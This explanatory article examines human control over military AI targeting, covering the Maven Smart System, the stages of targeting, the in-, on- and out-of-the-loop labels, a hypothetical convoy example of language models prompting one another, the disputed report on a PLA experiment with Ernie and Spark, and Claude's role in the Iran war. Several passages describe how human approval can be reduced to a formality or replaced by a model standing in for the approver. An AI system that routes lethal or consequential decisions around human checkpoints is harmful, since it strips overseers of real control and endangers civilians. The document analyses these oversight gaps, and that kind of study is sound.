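# Human control over military AI systems that prompt one another

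## How AI advice enters a military decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find possible targets, rank them and suggest how to strike them, while a person normally has to approve the strike. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, credited AI tools with turning hours or days of work into seconds and said that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). Six months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep such decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). How far the two statements conflict depends on what happens before the human approves.

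The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated how a commander can select and strike a target using the Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for targeting. The commander watches drone video on a map display. A computer-vision model (software that has learned to recognise things in images) labels an object as a potential target, and a yellow box appears around it. When the commander selects the box, a second program proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike the object, and the screen compares their time to strike, distance and fuel. The commander picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives the details.

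Several programs shaped that recommendation before the commander saw it. The vision model marked only one object in the video. Other software put the detection on a map with data from other sensors, which can include radar and intercepted signals. The ranking program put some weapons at the top of the list and others so far down that a person in a hurry may never see them. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, as CSIS notes, but checking labels does not reveal objects the model missed.

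### Software that advises

Programs like these are decision-support systems, which gather, sort or interpret information and recommend options to a person who decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats the category as broad, including tools that inform decisions on whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and what strategy to follow. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) also lists the transport of weapons as an example.

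The political scientist Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sorts the uses of AI by what the output does for the reader. Descriptive tools collect and present data, predictive tools use patterns in past data to estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive tools advise on what to do. The commander's screen mixes these types. The yellow box is descriptive, marking what is probably a launcher, and the ranked list of weapons is prescriptive, but both appear in the same interface and look about equally factual.

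A large language model is more general than a vision model, which does one narrow job. It has learned from text, and often from images, to respond to a prompt, which is any text or other input it receives from a person or another program. CSIS reports that in targeting, language models let officers ask questions in ordinary language and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from vision models. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan steps, use tools and act on the results. In March 2026, Palantir, which builds the Maven platform, published an example in which an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next.

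### Six steps from request to order

The U.S. Department of Defense's (2018) targeting manual defined targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching the appropriate response to them. The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Citing internal documents that Bloomberg saw, Amoussou (2026) writes in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the new version opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

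In practice the work passes through many hands. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* divides it into six steps, which appear in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. A list of the targeting tasks that AI-enabled tools now assist or perform comes from a London think tank, the Royal United Services Institute, in RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. Laid side by side, the two look like this:

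1. A commander asks for targeting options in a particular scenario. Nothing on RUSI's list replaces the request itself, though a language model can help the staff interpret what an adversary intends.
2. An intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Software can merge the data, then spot, classify and track objects. Maven also cross-references public and secret information to propose targets. Such a proposal, from a person or a machine, is a target nomination.
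3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with the munitions available. Maven does this too.
4. A lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes. Software can supply the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property near the target.
5. The Strategy and Plans Directorate converts the database into a war plan. AI tools can create possible courses of action, model and test them, and put them in order of priority.
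6. Operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders for the units that will carry it out. Software can assign forces and weapons and synchronise them.

Joshi's list ends with the order, but the targeting process continues with the strike and an assessment of the damage. Software also helps with that assessment.

RUSI stresses that no single machine turns raw data into an approved target, and that the level of automation differs from task to task. But each step uses the output of the step before it. The lawyer advises on targets already in the database, and the planners arrange those same targets into a campaign. A commander who signs the final order is accepting earlier judgements by both people and software, and the order does not necessarily show which is which. In RUSI's assessment, the degree of human oversight over AI-enabled functions in the war in Iran remains unclear.

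### When advice becomes part of a weapon

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense policy known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which to engage. David Deptula, a retired U.S. Air Force general, drew a looser distinction when he told Task & Purpose that AI can support or control the "kill chain", the military's name for the sequence that ends in a strike.

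Human approval can be one step within a single piece of software. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that elements of their platform can automate the chain from sensor to weapon to the point where a person approves a target and the system makes the remaining connections. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval over a phone or tablet link, Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*.

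Suppose a drone camera feeds a chain of programs. A vision model labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher, a second program chooses a weapon, and an "approve" button appears on a soldier's tablet. If nothing can fire until the soldier presses the button, the two programs are decision support. Now suppose someone reconfigures the chain so that the order goes through without the soldier's approval. The camera and code are the same, and the vision model mistakes trucks for launchers as often as before. But the chain now selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so the two programs have become part of an autonomous weapon system.

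The American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. The military therefore uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, by design and operating procedure, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

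Sometimes the switch happens in the middle of a fight. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but when more threats come in than a person can track, the operator turns on an automatic mode and the gun engages them by itself. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, uses the case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) to argue that automatic mode still involves human judgement, since a commander authorised the system and an operator chose the mode. That seems right as far as responsibility goes, but this judgement differs from that of the soldier with the tablet because it covers whatever flies at the ship in the next few minutes rather than a particular target.

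A system's classification determines which rules apply. Some autonomous weapons need two extra reviews by senior Pentagon officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons need neither, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Just Security points out that it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps in a row would fall. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, which gave the Pentagon an opportunity to settle the question. Decision support has also stayed off the formal agenda of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons because, in theory, a human makes the decision. In *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, Nadibaidze considers this reason weak because the presence of a human does not guarantee much human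 involvement.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, officials and campaigners often use three labels for the human role. A human *in* the loop must authorise each use of force, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. With a human *on* the loop, the system detects targets and fires on them by itself while a person supervises, sometimes with only a brief chance to veto. A human *out of* the loop (or "off" it, in Bode's wording) neither authorises nor supervises the use of force.

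All three labels describe the moment of firing, which is the last step. They don't indicate who built the target database, how old its entries are or whether anybody checked them. Bode objects that focusing on the end of the process draws attention away from earlier stages such as data preparation, and that a person placed at the end may provide only the appearance of "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that control over force must be real and not merely formal.

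The worst known error of the Iran war supports this. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people. The building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to Defense One's report on the Pentagon's preliminary investigation. That would mean the mistake entered at step two, in the database. It is unclear whether AI played any part, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If an officer reviewed the target before the strike, as US practice supposedly requires, the "human in the loop" label was accurate even though the school remained on the target list.

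Horowitz wants to drop the labels for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks the word "loop" implies continuous human oversight, which ordinary weapons have never had; nobody can overrule some guided missiles once they have left the aircraft. He prefers to speak of human judgement. He also points out that the Pentagon's directive does not require humans to select all targets, contrary to a common belief. Defense One states that Pentagon policy does require this, and senior officers have made similar remarks. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz says his office deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". For nuclear weapons, however, the United States committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

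### What the law asks of planners and commanders

Under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, those who plan or decide on an attack may direct it only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives (distinction). They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate (proportionality). As the ICRC summarises the rules, they must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian losses, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it (precaution).

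An object is a military objective only if it qualifies by its "nature, location, purpose, or use", as the Guide to Humanitarian Law puts it, and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A camera can show where a building is and roughly what kind it is. The building's current use is harder to see from above, and its purpose is harder still, so a vision model's label can settle only part of the legal question.

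The ICRC holds that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, not the system itself. It accepts that decision support may help to reduce civilian harm, provided that it does not hinder or replace human decisions. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told senators in 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. CNN reported that the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the chain AI may be used. The law also covers those who *plan* an attack, as well as those who decide on it. The duty to verify a target therefore also falls on the people who assemble the database, match the weapons and draft the plan, steps in which software now does much of the work.

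## How one AI system can prompt another without a person

Some programs that help build target lists or strike plans are language models, which run only when they receive a prompt. A staff member can write the prompt, or a program can write it from another program's output and then use the answer to prompt the next program. Programs that prompt one another and feed back the results, with no person involved between steps, form a machine-to-machine loop.

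This is not specific to military systems. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, an agent from the American company OpenAI that writes and edits computer code, works internally. A loop for military planning would handle different data, but its parts would be much the same.

### The loop, step by step

A language model cannot read a radar or open a file by itself. Ordinary software around the model does those jobs and makes up most of the loop.

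1. Software turns data into text or a picture. A sensor reading becomes a sentence, or a list of positions becomes a map.
2. A program fills in a prompt. A programmer has usually written a template beforehand, with blanks for the new data. The program also adds standing instructions and a list of tools that the model may use, such as a database search.
3. The model responds, either with an answer or with a request to use one of the tools.
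4. Software checks the format. If the next program needs a route number and an arrival time, the software looks for those two items and can ask the model to try again if one is missing. A wrong route number in the right place passes this check.
5. The output becomes input. The software carries out the tool request and adds the result to the prompt, or it copies the answer into a template for a different model. Then the cycle repeats.
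6. A rule ends the loop. Codex stops when the model returns a message for the user and no further tool request. A programmer can also set a time limit or a maximum number of rounds.

According to Bolin, one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls in Codex. Each time, the software sends the model the whole record so far plus the newest result, so a sentence that enters early normally stays in the prompt for the rest of the run. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, Codex automatically replaces a record that grows too long with a shorter one, part of which is encrypted. A person could not then tell exactly what the model was working from just by reading the new record.

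### A convoy changes its route

In a hypothetical case, trucks are carrying drinking water to a relief camp when a flood covers the bridge on their road. Two language models share the planning, with one choosing routes and the other checking fuel.

A gauge on the bridge reports the water level. A program compares the level with a safety limit, marks the road as closed and fills in a template. The route model receives this prompt: "Convoy 12 must reach the camp today. Route 1 is closed. Routes 2 and 3 are open. Choose the route with the earliest arrival. Give the route number and the arrival time." It returns "Route 3, 16:40". The answer passes the format check because it contains a route number and an arrival time.

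A second template turns that answer into a prompt for the fuel model: "Convoy 12 will take Route 3. It has fuel for 180 kilometres. Look up the length of the route and check that the fuel is sufficient." The fuel model requests the look-up, and the software returns 210 kilometres. The fuel model writes, "Route 3 is too long for the fuel on board. Choose another route." The software sends those two sentences to the route model as its next prompt, and the route model answers, "Route 2, 17:30". Route 2 is slow but only 160 kilometres long. The fuel model returns "Plan complete", the phrase that ends the loop.

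On the dispatcher's screen there is now one line, "Send Convoy 12 by Route 2, arriving 17:30", with an approve button next to it.

No person wrote the instruction to choose another route. A dispatcher who had seen it might have replied that the depot had plenty of diesel, and the water could have arrived up to fifty minutes earlier. But the template asked for a route and not for fuel, and the line on the screen gives the dispatcher no reason to ask. People could have stepped in at many points:

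| Point in the run | What a person could do |
|---|---|
| Before any run | Write the templates, choose the models and tools, set the stopping rule |
| The gauge reports high water | Read the figure, correct it, decide whether to start the run |
| The first prompt is ready | Read or edit it before the route model receives it |
| The route model returns Route 3 | Read, edit or reject the answer |
| The fuel model requests a look-up | Approve or refuse the request |
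| The fuel model asks for another route | Read the message, or replace it with an order to add fuel |
| Any moment before the end | Halt the run |
| The recommendation reaches the screen | Approve, change or reject it |

People acted only before and after the run just described. The programmer could have required a person to act at any of the other points by adding an approval point, a step where the process stops until a named person accepts or rejects the output. Each approval point would have delayed the convoy's new orders a little.

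### Design, start, run and end

People can take part in the design of a loop, at the start of a run, during the run and at its end. The phrase "no human involvement" is unclear unless it specifies the stage, because it may be true of one stage and false of the others.

Human involvement in the design is hard to avoid, and it reaches further than the user may notice. In Codex, the first prompt contains standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may do and details of the computer it is working on, followed by the user's request. The software labels some of these items as having higher priority than the request. Some of the points at which the agent must ask the user's permission to run a command depend on a template that somebody at OpenAI wrote. Bolin adds that the "sandbox", a set of limits on what the agent can touch, covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools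 that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

A person may start the run with an order, or a clock or sensor may trigger it, as the bridge gauge did. Automatic triggers are now a normal feature of agent products. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes software that works continuously through a schedule or a queue of tasks, with a person stepping in only when something fails.

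People seem to supervise a run differently as they gain experience. Anthropic, another American AI company, studied millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the longest unsupervised sessions lasted more than forty minutes. Experienced users were less likely to approve each action but interrupted more often when something looked unusual, so they had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, because a bad edit is usually easy to undo, but it works less well if the first sign of trouble comes after an irreversible action.

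When officials promise human control, as Admiral Cooper did, they usually mean control at the final stage. Such a promise could be true even if no person had read anything between the first sensor report and the recommendation.

### The report about Ernie and Spark

The best-known claim that an army had built such a loop comes from *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*, an article in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post on 12 January 2024. It described an experimental AI at a laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The military AI supposedly turned sensor data and front-line reports into text or images and sent them to two commercial language models, Ernie from the search company Baidu and Spark from the AI firm iFlytek. After the models replied that they understood, the military AI wrote further prompts for them on tasks such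 as combat simulation. The newspaper called the process "completely free of human involvement".

Baidu replied the next day that it had no partnership with the researchers' institution and no knowledge of the project. It said that if the researchers had used its model, they would have used the public version. Its Hong Kong shares still fell by more than 11.5 per cent on the Monday. The Week's *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* (2024), a news-agency story, attributed the fall to fear that the United States might sanction Baidu as it had sanctioned the telecommunications company Huawei. That evening Baidu added that it provides no customised services to the military, according to TechNode's *Baidu denies report of partnership with Chinese military organizations* (2024).

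The newspaper's article first said that the laboratory had forged a "physical link" between its AI and the two models. The editors changed this to say that the laboratory had "tested" its AI on them. They kept the sentence about human involvement, although the article also said that the researchers had given no details of how the two systems were connected. Other outlets repeated the sentence, including iHLS in *China’s New AI Model Predicts Movements on the Battlefield*.

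Baidu's denial is plausible as a statement about its business relations. Richard Windsor, an analyst quoted by Mobile World Live, pointed out that the owners of public language models can't control who uses them. But an army could build an automatic loop around a public model without its maker knowing, so whether a program or a person wrote the prompts has to be determined from the research paper rather than from Baidu's denial.

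### What the researchers did

*Research on situation awareness agent based on large models* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2024) proposes in its abstract a framework for a "situation awareness agent", software that would form a picture of a battlefield and work out how it might develop. The agent would have separate components for memory, planning, execution and evaluation. Four researchers at the PLA's Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou wrote the paper, which came out in December 2023 and then appeared in the second 2024 issue of *Command Control & Simulation*, a Chinese journal. OODA Loop's *Baidu sinks most since 2022 despite denying links to PLA AI* reports that, during the row over Baidu's alleged links to the PLA, readers in Hong Kong and Taiwan got an error message at the paper's web address, though the link still worked in mainland China.

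Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* reproduces long passages of the Chinese text with English translations. Zichen Wang, who founded this newsletter about China, wrote the rebuttal, and his colleague Yuxuan Jia added a critique of the paper. Wang spent eleven years at Xinhua, China's state news agency, before joining the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank that calls itself non-governmental and relies partly on corporate donations. He also holds awards from the Chinese authorities, according to CSIS's *A New Generation of Chinese Intellectuals*. He is therefore not neutral in a dispute between a Hong Kong newspaper and a large Chinese company. But he printed the original beside his translation, so readers of Chinese can check it, and the original supports him on the main point.

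That point is that the military AI in the newspaper report did not yet exist. Sun's team called its work "a preliminary idea and attempt" to build an agent. The section on experiments contains three prompts and three answers:

- The researchers gave Ernie a description of Libyan and American forces and asked how the Americans would organise an air attack.
- They asked Ernie how Libya should respond if it learned of the American deployment. The answer recommended, among other things, concentrating air-defence missiles around likely targets such as Tripoli and Benghazi.
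- They gave Spark a map of the 1991 Gulf War and asked for the next moves of six American and allied forces.

The first two prompts resemble a loop because the answer to the first became an assumption in the second. Software would carry the answer forward in the planned agent, but Wang concludes that the researchers typed in the test prompts themselves, like any other user, since Ernie was not designed to prompt itself.

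He is probably right, but a short script could have sent the same questions, and the printed passages don't describe how the team entered them. In one sentence of the paper, "an agent" describes the battlefield in natural language, which may have misled the newspaper. The next paragraph explains how to build the prompt from what is known about both armies, but the Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, so Wang's translation adds "[we]" in brackets.

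The map's origin is clearer. The newspaper attributed the map to the military AI, but Sun's team wrote that it had converted a map from a classic battle into an image. Pekingnology found two published maps with the same arrows and symbols.

### "Fully automatic"

Wang traces the phrase about human involvement to the Chinese word 全自动, which ordinarily means "fully automatic". Sun's team uses the word in explaining intelligent situational deduction. Machines would use existing knowledge of warfare to combine reasonable moves for both sides, then work out the result of the fighting "fully automatically".

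Wang prefers to translate the word as "of its own volition", and takes it to refer to a chatbot that uses its own answer as its next prompt. This translation is strained and doesn't help him much, since such a chatbot would be running without a person between the steps. His case is stronger if the word keeps its usual meaning, because the sentence defines what the researchers want machines to do and doesn't describe how they tested Ernie. The newspaper mistakenly applied the word to the test.

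Sun's team planned an agent that would run automatically but leave the final decision to people. They wrote in the introduction that it would generate possible developments for humans to use in making that decision. In the tests, people chose the battles, wrote or assembled the prompts, apparently entered each one themselves, and judged the answers afterwards.

### A forecast of 1986

The newspaper said one experiment simulated an American invasion of Libya in 2011 and the models "successfully predicted" the next American move. However, the forces in the prompt and in Ernie's answer are from a different year. The prompt listed 24 F-111F bombers and named Muammar Gaddafi's residence at the Aziziyah barracks in Tripoli as a target. Ernie's answer added EF-111 electronic-warfare planes, A-6E attack aircraft and the aircraft carriers *America* and *Coral Sea*.

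All of these took part in the American raid on Libya in April 1986, according to the U.S. Air Force's *1986 - Operation El Dorado Canyon*. Twenty-four F-111s set out from England with five EF-111s, the two carriers launched 14 A-6Es, and the Aziziyah barracks was one of the targets. The KC-10 tankers in Ernie's answer also appear in U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *Historical highlight*, an account for the raid's fortieth anniversary. The F-111 could not have flown in 2011, because the Air Force retired it in 1996, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *General Dynamics F-111F Aardvark*. Jia also dates the scenario to 1986, but she names Operation Prairie Fire, a naval clash in the Gulf of Sidra the month before. The aircraft and target fit the April raid better.

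Ernie was trained on a huge amount of text, which may well have included accounts of the raid. If so, it could have described the raid from those accounts without predicting anything. Jia raises this objection and faults the team for not printing the prompts and answers in full.

The researchers also included part of the answer in the prompt. They asked Ernie to assume that the Americans would first destroy Libya's air defences and then make massed strikes on the main targets. Jia notes that the real attack was divided in the same way. The printed version of the prompt omits part of the list of forces, so the researchers may have supplied the carriers and the other aircraft too. Ernie could have reproduced these details from its training data, copied them from the prompt or worked them out, and the experiment does not show which. A better test would use a battle that is not in the model's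 training data and a scoring method fixed in advance.

Parts of the answer were poor. The prompt was a request for the route of the American reconnaissance flights, but the printed answer gives a distribution of aircraft and a number of pilots, with no route. It also places the A-6Es in the Third Air Force, although in 1986 they flew from the carriers.

Sun's team was less impressed than the newspaper. The researchers found the tasks that Ernie assigned to each type of aircraft "somewhat general". After the second prompt, they wrote that the model had some ability to predict, but not enough for the situation awareness they wanted, which would need several phases and possible branches. They considered Spark's answer about the Gulf War more specific because of the map, though Spark may also have drawn on published histories of the war.

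### What ordinary software can do in 2026

In 2023, military researchers asked two commercial chatbots about old battles and published a plan for an agent that would do more. They did not show a military system prompting a commercial model without a person, but the technique already existed. The paper lists AutoGPT, MetaGPT and other agents as examples of what the team had in mind, and AutoGPT could write its own next prompt.

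Later Chinese papers describe working loops, though only in simulation. In *A decision architecture for unmanned surface vessel swarms using large language models*, a vision model detects boats and other objects at sea. A prompt template describes the detections in ordinary language, and a language model uses this description and some calculation tools to produce commands for a group of unmanned boats. Control software then adjusts the steering, and no person has to write anything at any point in the process. In simulated pursuits, four boats surrounded a fifth in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for an older method that followed fixed rules. In battles of ten boats against ten, the success rate rose from 25 to 75 per cent.

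The conversion from detections to words was correct 93.5 per cent of the time, so about one description in fifteen was already wrong when it reached the commanding model. Whether such errors shrink or grow further along the chain is a separate question.

Zou, Ding and colleagues at Zhejiang University and an aircraft design institute in Chengdu built a similar circuit, described in *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*. Their software describes the situation in text, sends it to a general-purpose model such as GPT or DeepSeek, and converts the answer into instructions for a simulated swarm. The team did not need a model made for war, because the military part of the system was in the templates and the software around the model.

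Commercial products now supply much of that software ready-made. Osmani lists features of Claude Code and Codex that let an agent start on a schedule, call other agents, use tools, review the results and continue to the next task. A competent programmer could quickly build the convoy example with them. In January 2024, the claim that one AI system had prompted another with nobody in between seemed sensational, but office software now does this routinely. This does not mean that any particular army has connected such a loop to its weapons or target lists, which would also require secure networks, access to data and permission.

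A model can also replace the person who makes the final decision. In *Intelligent simulation and decision support for abnormal carrier-based aircraft takeoff and landing*, a language model proposes ways an emergency on an aircraft carrier's deck might develop. A second model, standing in for the deck commander, chooses among the proposals, and the cycle runs for many rounds. The substitution does no harm there because the purpose is to create practice cases for real commanders. In a live system, the same arrangement would put a model where a person should give approval, and the programs further down the chain would run just as they do after a human decision.

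## What armed forces have connected so far

Armies keep the prompts and logs of their AI systems secret, so most of the evidence comes from demonstrations, speeches, contract notices and leaks. Even Maven, the best-documented system, is partly hidden. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the Pentagon classifies the programme's budget and has kept it exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. His article reviews *Project Maven*, a book for which the journalist Katrina Manson conducted hundreds of interviews.

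### Maven, link by link

The name Maven refers to both a Pentagon programme and a software platform. The programme, Project Maven, began in 2017 and produces computer-vision models, among other things. The platform, the Maven Smart System, receives the models' detections. CSIS distinguishes the two because the detections are one of many feeds into the platform. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since.

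Before the Maven platform existed, staff carried results from one program to the next. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described eight or nine systems "where humans were literally moving detections left and right". This was slow, but it meant that a person handled each detection before it moved on. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief now counts "six, eight, ten" systems that Maven has replaced.

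The links in the platform, as far as public accounts describe them, are these:

| Link | What passes | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors to detection models | Drone video, satellite images | Little, since the models exist because analysts could not watch it all |
| Detection models to the map | Labels and positions | Analysts review the labels |
| Map and databases to the target list | Target nominations, which the software can rank | Officers supposedly review each target before a strike order |
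| Target to the weapon-ranking program | The chosen target, with the distance, fuel and time to strike of each available weapon | A user selects the target, picks a weapon and orders the strike |
| Strike to damage assessment | Sensor images and damage reports | Users watch the effects |
| Damage assessment to the next target list | Results of the strike | Unclear |

The last link would lead from a strike back to new targets. The Arms Control Association writes that after an attack the system can review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. If so, the system uses the result of one strike to help nominate the next target, and an officer may first see that result as a new target list. But the association gives no source for this description, and the Pentagon's public demonstration ends with a user watching the strike.

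The first link was unreliable for years. Special operations troops in Somalia received Maven's first models at the end of 2017, found them useless and disconnected them. The models later helped at times, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of the detections were still wrong. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put the models' overall accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and the models' accuracy in conditions such as bad weather at below 30 per cent, according to Air Force Times. The Pentagon has had two years to improve the models since then, so these figures are a poor guide to their current accuracy.

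In another recent link, one program checks what another supplies and reports possible errors to a person. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school in Minab as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform. It now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building has a military or a civilian use. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) notes in a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, so a wrong entry stays there until someone changes it.

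### How many people use it, and how fast

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a plan to give Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a senior Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months is roughly right.

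These are people with access to the platform, and most of them probably never approve a strike. The same official said that the Pentagon was extending Maven to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau. Stanley credited the platform with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. In October 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed a much larger saving: planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, or about 14 seconds per strike (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar's company sells the product. His figure also covers only planning,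 so other people may check the targets before or after. Still, a saving that large is hard to imagine unless programs pass most of their results directly to one another.

### From Maven to Ukrainian launchers

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps also used Maven to find potential targets for Ukraine's army. The Americans called each package of target information a "point of interest" to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia themselves. A package often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 70 packages on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Ukraine found it easier to strike the targets once the United States had supplied HIMARS, a launcher that fires GPS-guided missiles.

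American officers sent the packages and Ukrainians decided whether to fire, so this link was not a machine-to-machine loop. But the recipient can't tell from a position and a time whether a model or an analyst identified the object, or with how much confidence. If a package contained nothing else, the Ukrainian officer could judge whether the target was worth a missile but had to trust that it had been identified correctly.

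Human review in the American system could be quick. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps at the time, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system and predicted that "all this stuff will become automated". NATO acquired its own version of Maven from Palantir in spring 2025.

### What Claude did in the war with Iran

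Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Inside Maven, Claude worked beneath Palantir software that offers several tools. One answers questions about documents a user uploads. Another, Maven Agent Studio, provides assistants with their own information and tools. Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code.

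Such a function could contain a prompt template like the ones in the convoy example. The product therefore has the parts for an automatic loop, but CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, does not report that anyone has assembled one for targeting.

Press reports from the first days of the war described a large role for Claude. According to The News, three people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that the system, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to provide targets in real time and rank them by priority. The Post also wrote that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, according to The Decoder. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". According to the Arms Control Association,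 commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.

Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, as an add-on that helped to synchronise Maven's other modules and models, much like a sophisticated interface for the operator, and did not directly recommend targets. The article's reasons are that the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model, and that Joshi described Claude's job as synchronising.

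These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most of the press reports describe Maven as a whole, so the phrase "the system suggested targets" does not identify which program suggested them. The Journal's list is about Claude itself, but "target identification" could mean proposing a building or only summarising a file about one. Defense One's first reason also proves little, because even if older programs could find targets before Claude was added, officers may still have preferred to use Claude.

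Synchronising modules can also affect the target list. If an officer asks for the most urgent air-defence targets, a model that chooses which module to query and condenses the answers into ten lines influences what the officer sees first, even if it identified none of the targets itself. Language models can also find patterns across Maven's many detections, according to CSIS, and this is close to nominating targets.

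Claude most likely helped staff search, group and rank targets that other programs and analysts had proposed. It is less clear who wrote the prompts. In *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), the Soufan Center considers it likely that the military used Claude through Palantir's platforms, which let analysts query language models. If so, a person would have written the first prompt in an exchange, but software could still have written later ones.

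### Which models Maven uses now

Claude is no longer in Maven. The Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute over limits on military use, and in September a US appeals court upheld its blacklisting of the company (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That month Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", along with about 90 per cent of classified work overall (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By early October the BBC had learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

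Sankar listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. He was defending the switch, so his praise is weak evidence of the models' quality, but it confirms that Maven's users have both ChatGPT and Grok.

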